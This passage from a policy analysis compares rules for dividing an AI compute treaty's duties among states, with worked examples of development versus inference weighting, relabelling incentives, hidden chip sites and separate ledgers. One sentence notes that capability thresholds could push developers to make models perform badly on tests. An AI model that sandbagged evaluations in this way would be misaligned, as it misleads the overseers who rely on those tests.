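Adding internal inference to the count is meant to capture work that never reaches the public. Ord warns that companies could make their leading models much more intelligent without outsiders knowing, because the European threshold requires oversight only once a model is on the market. A large amount of internal inference could be an early sign of such hidden improvements and of the use of research agents.

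The internal-inference rule changes the division of duties very little, though. In the example, no share moves by more than 0.7 percentage points, because the states with developers already have nearly all the development compute. Inspectors would also need companies' internal records, which are harder to check than invoices to customers, and the rule leaves out anyone who runs a research fleet on another developer's model. Internal inference is more useful as an item that states must report than as part of a formula for shares.

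### The whole stock

A rule that counts every chip needs no information about what the chips do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, distinguishes the size of a workload from its type and calls measuring the size "compute accounting". It points out that a customer's total compute is useful even if nobody knows what the customer ran, because no single workload can be larger than the total. Similarly, the number of chips a state has limits how many it can use for training, however it describes them.

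Counting the whole stock therefore measures what a state could do, while the other four rules depend on what the state says it is doing. That is an advantage in a treaty meant to guard against a state suddenly beginning a large training run. This data is also the easiest to collect, since inspectors only have to find the chips, count them and record their types.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) considers a similar rule for a single model, under which all the compute used to develop and deploy it would count towards the legal threshold. Cloud companies would report any customer whose inference compute exceeded the model's training compute by a set amount, unless the use was authorised or the customer was trusted. He accepts that this is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because somebody has to learn what the compute is for. A national total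 avoids that problem because nobody has to examine individual customers.

The whole-stock rule fails to distinguish between uses of chips. It counts a hospital's chips as heavily as those in a training cluster. It also does not lower a state's contribution if the state stops a training programme and uses the chips to serve customers, even if that is what the treaty's other members want.

### A weight on inference

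The weighted rule suits anyone who thinks that running models adds some risk, but less per chip than making them. Large fleets are one reason to think it adds risk, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions market manipulation and disinformation as further ways to misuse them. A weight between 0 and 1 counts inference compute, but for less than the same amount of training compute.

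The obvious weakness is that nobody has measured w. The closest thing in print is a conversion rate that Pistillo and Villalobos propose for individual models. They start from the amount of inference compute per request that is normal for a model of a given size. If a developer uses 1,000 times the normal amount, they would treat the model as if it had taken about 100 times as much training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then count as a 10^26 model and cross the European threshold. (Their worked example raises inference from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP and calls this three orders of magnitude. It is four, so they probably meant 10^14.)

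This conversion can't be used to set w because it depends on how much compute a model spends on each request. A state that answered ten requests would get the same addition as one that answered a billion. The conversion also adds 99 × 10^24 FLOP that no chip performed. That is reasonable for estimating a model's capability, but the total in a national account has to be consistent with the chips that exist.

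Negotiators would have to agree on w with little evidence, and each state would prefer the value that suited its mix of uses. Using the weight also requires reliably separating development compute from inference compute. If the data are poor, a formula with w = 0.3 looks more exact than a count of chips but may be less accurate.

### Only the inference of capable models

Counting inference only from models above a capability level comes closest to measuring what people fear. If every state ran the same mix of models, this rule would be equivalent to multiplying all inference by a weight w, equal to the fraction that ran on models above that level. The two rules give different results only when some states run more dangerous models than others, and they should differ in that case.

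The effect on C is large. Its share would range from 1.1 per cent if all its inference chips ran small models to 17.9 per cent if they all ran models above the level, such as a leading American or Chinese one. The higher figure exceeds C's share under the whole-stock rule because C's inference would count in full, while only half of A's would.

C would therefore have a strong reason to misreport which models its chips were running. Ansari lists such misreporting among the ways a company or state that runs models could cheat. Ansari also rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Privacy makes the problem worse, because evidence about which model answered a request often includes the request itself.

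The rule also counts a model just below the level as nothing, so developers have a reason to stop there or to make their models perform badly on the tests. The level has to change as models improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes one draft treaty whose members would meet at least once a year to review its compute threshold. A capability level would need review at least as often, and every revision would change the members' shares.

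### When a higher weight raises a state's share

Let D and I now be the world's development and inference chips, and D_i and I_i those of one state. Under the weighted rule the state's share is

(D_i + wI_i) / (D + wI).

As w rises, the share changes at the rate

(I_i × D − D_i × I) / (D + wI)².

The bottom of this fraction is always positive, so the share rises exactly when I_i × D is greater than D_i × I. Dividing both sides by D_i × D gives

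I_i / D_i > I / D.

A higher weight on inference therefore raises a state's share if its ratio of inference to development is above the world's, and lowers its share if the ratio is below. In the example, the world's ratio is 7.3 to 6.7, or 1.09. A's ratio is 1, so its share falls slightly. B's is 0.25, so its share falls a lot. C's is 19, so its share rises.

There is another way to see this. A state's share is an average of its share of the world's development and its share of the world's inference:

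share = (1 − λ) × D_i/D + λ × I_i/I, where λ = wI / (D + wI).

State A has 75 per cent of the development and 68 per cent of the inference, so the choice of w changes its share little. State C has 1.5 per cent of the development and 26 per cent of the inference, so its share depends heavily on w. The choice matters most to states with an unusual mix of development and inference, and it doesn't affect a state whose mix matches the world's.

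China may be one of the unusual states. By the rough estimates given earlier, the United States has about seven times China's stock of chips, but uses about 49 per cent of it for work other than inference, against 22 per cent in China. On those figures, the American total would be about 16 times China's if only development counted (w = 0), 10 times at w = 0.3 and seven times if the whole stock counted equally (w = 1). More than half of that fall occurs between w = 0 and w = 0.3, so states would have reason to contest even a small w.

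The symbol λ also has a useful meaning. It is the fraction of the world total that comes from inference. At w = 0.3 in the example it is 25 per cent. "How much of the risk from the world's AI chips comes from running models?" is a hard question, but negotiators can at least discuss it. Few people have an opinion about whether w should be 0.2 or 0.4. Once they agree on λ, the weight follows:

w = λ / (1 − λ) × D / I.

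They would also have to decide whether to fix w or λ. If the world's inference doubled while development stayed the same, a fixed w of 0.3 would raise inference's share of the total from 25 to 40 per cent. That increase would be justified if the new inference were as risky as the old, but too large if most of it were used to summarise search results.

### What a false label is worth

If a state relabels x units of development compute as inference in its declaration and changes nothing else, its total loses x and gains wx, a net fall of (1 − w)x. This fall shrinks from x at w = 0 to zero at w = 1.

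Suppose B declares an even split, with 1 million H100e in development and 1 million in inference, so that it has relabelled 0.6 million.

| Rule | B's share if honest | B's share after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Development only | 23.9% | 16.4% |
| Weighted inference, w = 0.3 | 19.3% | 15.3% |
| Whole stock | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The internal-inference and capable-models rules do no better than development only, because each leaves some inference out entirely. B can claim that its training chips are serving a public chatbot under the first rule, or running a small model below the capability level under the second, and again remove every relabelled unit from the count. Its share would fall from 23.3 to 16.4 per cent under the internal-inference rule and from 16.5 to 11.3 per cent under the capable-models rule.

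The lie would raise the other states' shares. A's would rise from 74.6 to 82 per cent if only development compute counted, so A would have good reason to check B's declaration closely. But A has no better way of measuring B's split than the inspectors do, and even honest declarations may be wrong by ten percentage points. An error of that size in B's split, or 0.2 million H100e, would lower B's share by 2.3 points if only development compute counted and by 1.3 points at w = 0.3. It would not change B's share if the whole stock counted.

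The weaker the checks, then, the stronger the case for a high w. One reason not to raise it all the way to 1 is that a false declaration and a real change have the same effect in the formula. If B really did stop training on 0.6 million H100e and used them to serve customers, its figure would fall by the same (1 − w) × 0.6 million. A weight of 1 would remove the reward for both. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* suggests that the real change can be worth rewarding. In its model, a regulator who worries about catastrophe finds extra compute for safety by reducing research to make AI more capable, rather than by rationing customers.

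A high weight also makes hiding inference chips more attractive. The table shows how much each action lowers a state's figure.

| Action, per unit of chips | Development only | w = 0.3 | Whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel development as inference | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Really move chips from development to inference | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Hide chips that do development | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hide chips that do inference | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

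*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies which parts of a treaty become impossible to enforce as the forbidden amount of compute shrinks, and concludes that finding hidden chips becomes impossible first. Satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

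Hidden sites are a very serious problem for a treaty that bans training runs, because a few may be enough to break it. They matter less for a national account. Under the development-only rule, B lowered its figure by relabelling 0.6 million H100e. To lower its figure by the same amount by hiding chips, a state would need 60 hidden sites of 10,000 H100e each, with chips, power and staff for all of them. Relabelling needs a false entry in a table, plus whatever it takes to mislead the inspectors. Relabelling is therefore the greater concern for a treaty that relies on national accounts.

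States can also label chips as idle. If B declared 0.6 million of its development chips idle, its share at w = 0.3 would fall to 13.5 per cent, lower than if it had declared them as inference chips. The account should therefore count idle and unexplained chips in full.

The same principle could apply to all chips. Each chip would count in full unless the state proved that it was doing inference, in which case it would get the lower weight. Suppose C accepted slow links and inspections at sites with 1 million of its 1.9 million inference chips. At w = 0.3, its figure would be 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.3 million, instead of 2 million. This rule would put the burden of proof on the state that benefits and give it a reason to accept better checks. The proof would be imperfect, because slow links cannot stop a site from generating rollouts for someone else's training run, but the discount could start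 small and grow as the checks improved.

### Whether inference charges for the same risk twice

Someone from A might object that the account already counted a model's risk when the model was trained. On this view, training made the model dangerous, and everything people do with it later is part of the same danger. If running the model then adds to C's total, the treaty has counted one risk twice.

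The objection has a point about how the total is divided. If the charge for development already includes an allowance for how much people will use the model, A is paying for use that takes place in C. But no computation is counted twice, since training the model and running it are separate computations. Nor does the amount collected increase, because a counting rule only divides a fixed total.

The remedy is to move that allowance to where the use happens. If a fifth of the charge for development stands for later use, that fifth can be removed from each state's charge and the total divided among the states in proportion to their inference. A's share then becomes 73.4 per cent, B's 20.2 and C's 6.4, the same shares that the weighted rule gives at w = 0.23. The objection is therefore an argument about the size of w. It supports w = 0 only if the amount of use makes no difference to the risk,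 or if the treaty is meant to charge developers' states for use wherever it happens.

The first condition is partly true. It holds for a thief who needs a model's help with one weapon, since that use adds almost nothing to a country's inference and training compute is the better guide to the risk. It is much less true of large fleets, which can attack many targets or do a great deal of research. The second condition is a defensible policy, because the developer built the model's safeguards. But the host basis was chosen because the host controls the chips, and A cannot switch off the chips in C.

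### States that run only foreign or open models

The dispute is clearest if C gives up its small development programme and only runs models made elsewhere. With 2 million H100e in inference, its share would be zero counting development only, 6.8 per cent at w = 0.3, and 14.3 per cent counting the whole stock.

C could argue that it has made nothing dangerous, so its share should be zero. This argument is strongest when the models are closed and run by foreign companies, which can monitor for misuse and withdraw the service, so another state already has a way to limit the risk. But C still has the chips. A later government could seize them and begin training, and a share of zero would have left no basis in the treaty for asking C to pay for the inspections that would reveal this.

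C's case is weaker with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer cannot see how C uses the model or take it back, and C is the only state that can stop a dangerous use within its borders. Ord argues that if models come to rely on heavy inference, it will matter less who has the weights and more who has the compute to run them. He concludes that open models would then become somewhat less worrying, since few people could afford to run them at scale. But C could, and by the same argument, states with large stocks of chips would become more of a concern.

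None of this justifies counting the training compute of a downloaded model in C's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would leave the compute behind existing open resources out of a project's total, and a national account should do the same. A's figure already includes the training compute if the model was trained there. If the model was trained in a state outside the treaty, no state's figure includes that compute, and the account records only the compute C uses for inference.

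Counting inference could also burden small countries that have just begun to use AI. Exempting the first 50,000 H100e in each state would remove most of these countries from the count. It would hardly affect states with large stocks, reducing C's from 2 million to 1.95 million and A's from 10 million to 9.95 million.

### Separate ledgers for separate duties

Instead of combining development and inference compute, a treaty could count them separately and base each duty on the quantity that gives rise to it.

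| Ledger | Duties tied to it |
|---|---|
| All chips in the country | Declaring sites, admitting inspectors, paying for inspections |
| Development compute | Reporting and approval of training runs, paying for tests of new models |
| Internal inference for AI research | Reporting the size of research fleets and what they do |
| Inference of models above a capability level | Monitoring for misuse, reporting incidents |

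The last two would fall mainly on the states of developers and operators, which have the records and the control over the models.

Published drafts already separate some of these quantities. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would have states report the amount and location of large concentrations of hardware, but it limits development. Scher and colleagues count chips for monitoring and FLOP for their limits on training. Koopmanschap and Barten list two more proposals, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, that set separate limits on total compute and on processing speed. Both would forbid more than 10^27 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would also forbid speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, about the peak 16-bit rate of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would forbid speeds above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. A limit on speed can restrict running a model as well as training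 one. None of the four proposals adds its two quantities together.

Separate ledgers also limit the damage from a false label. Suppose the treaty's budget is $100 million, with $60 million for inspecting sites and $40 million for testing new models. The states split the inspection costs in proportion to their chip stocks and the testing costs in proportion to their development compute. A pays $72.7 million, B $18.1 million and C $9.2 million. If B relabels 0.6 million H100e as before, it saves $3 million, compared with $7.5 million if the states split the whole budget by development compute.

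A single total with w = 0.42 would produce the same payments, so the ledgers still imply a weight. That weight depends on what the treaty spends on inspecting data centres and testing models, and it changes when the spending does. The states therefore have to argue about these costs, which an inspectorate can find out, rather than about how much risk an hour of inference adds compared with an hour of training, which nobody knows.

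Separate ledgers require more paperwork and negotiation because each needs its own definitions and checks. A state could also accept the ledgers that burden it least while holding up the rest. The ledgers for internal inference and capable models depend on the data that inspectors are least able to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that international proposals rely on tools, such as meters built into chips, that do not yet exist in a form good enough for a treaty. A treaty could therefore begin with the ledger of chips, which inspectors can check now, and a ledger of development compute with a generous allowance for error. States could report the other two for information, and attach duties to them only once inspectors could detect false entries.
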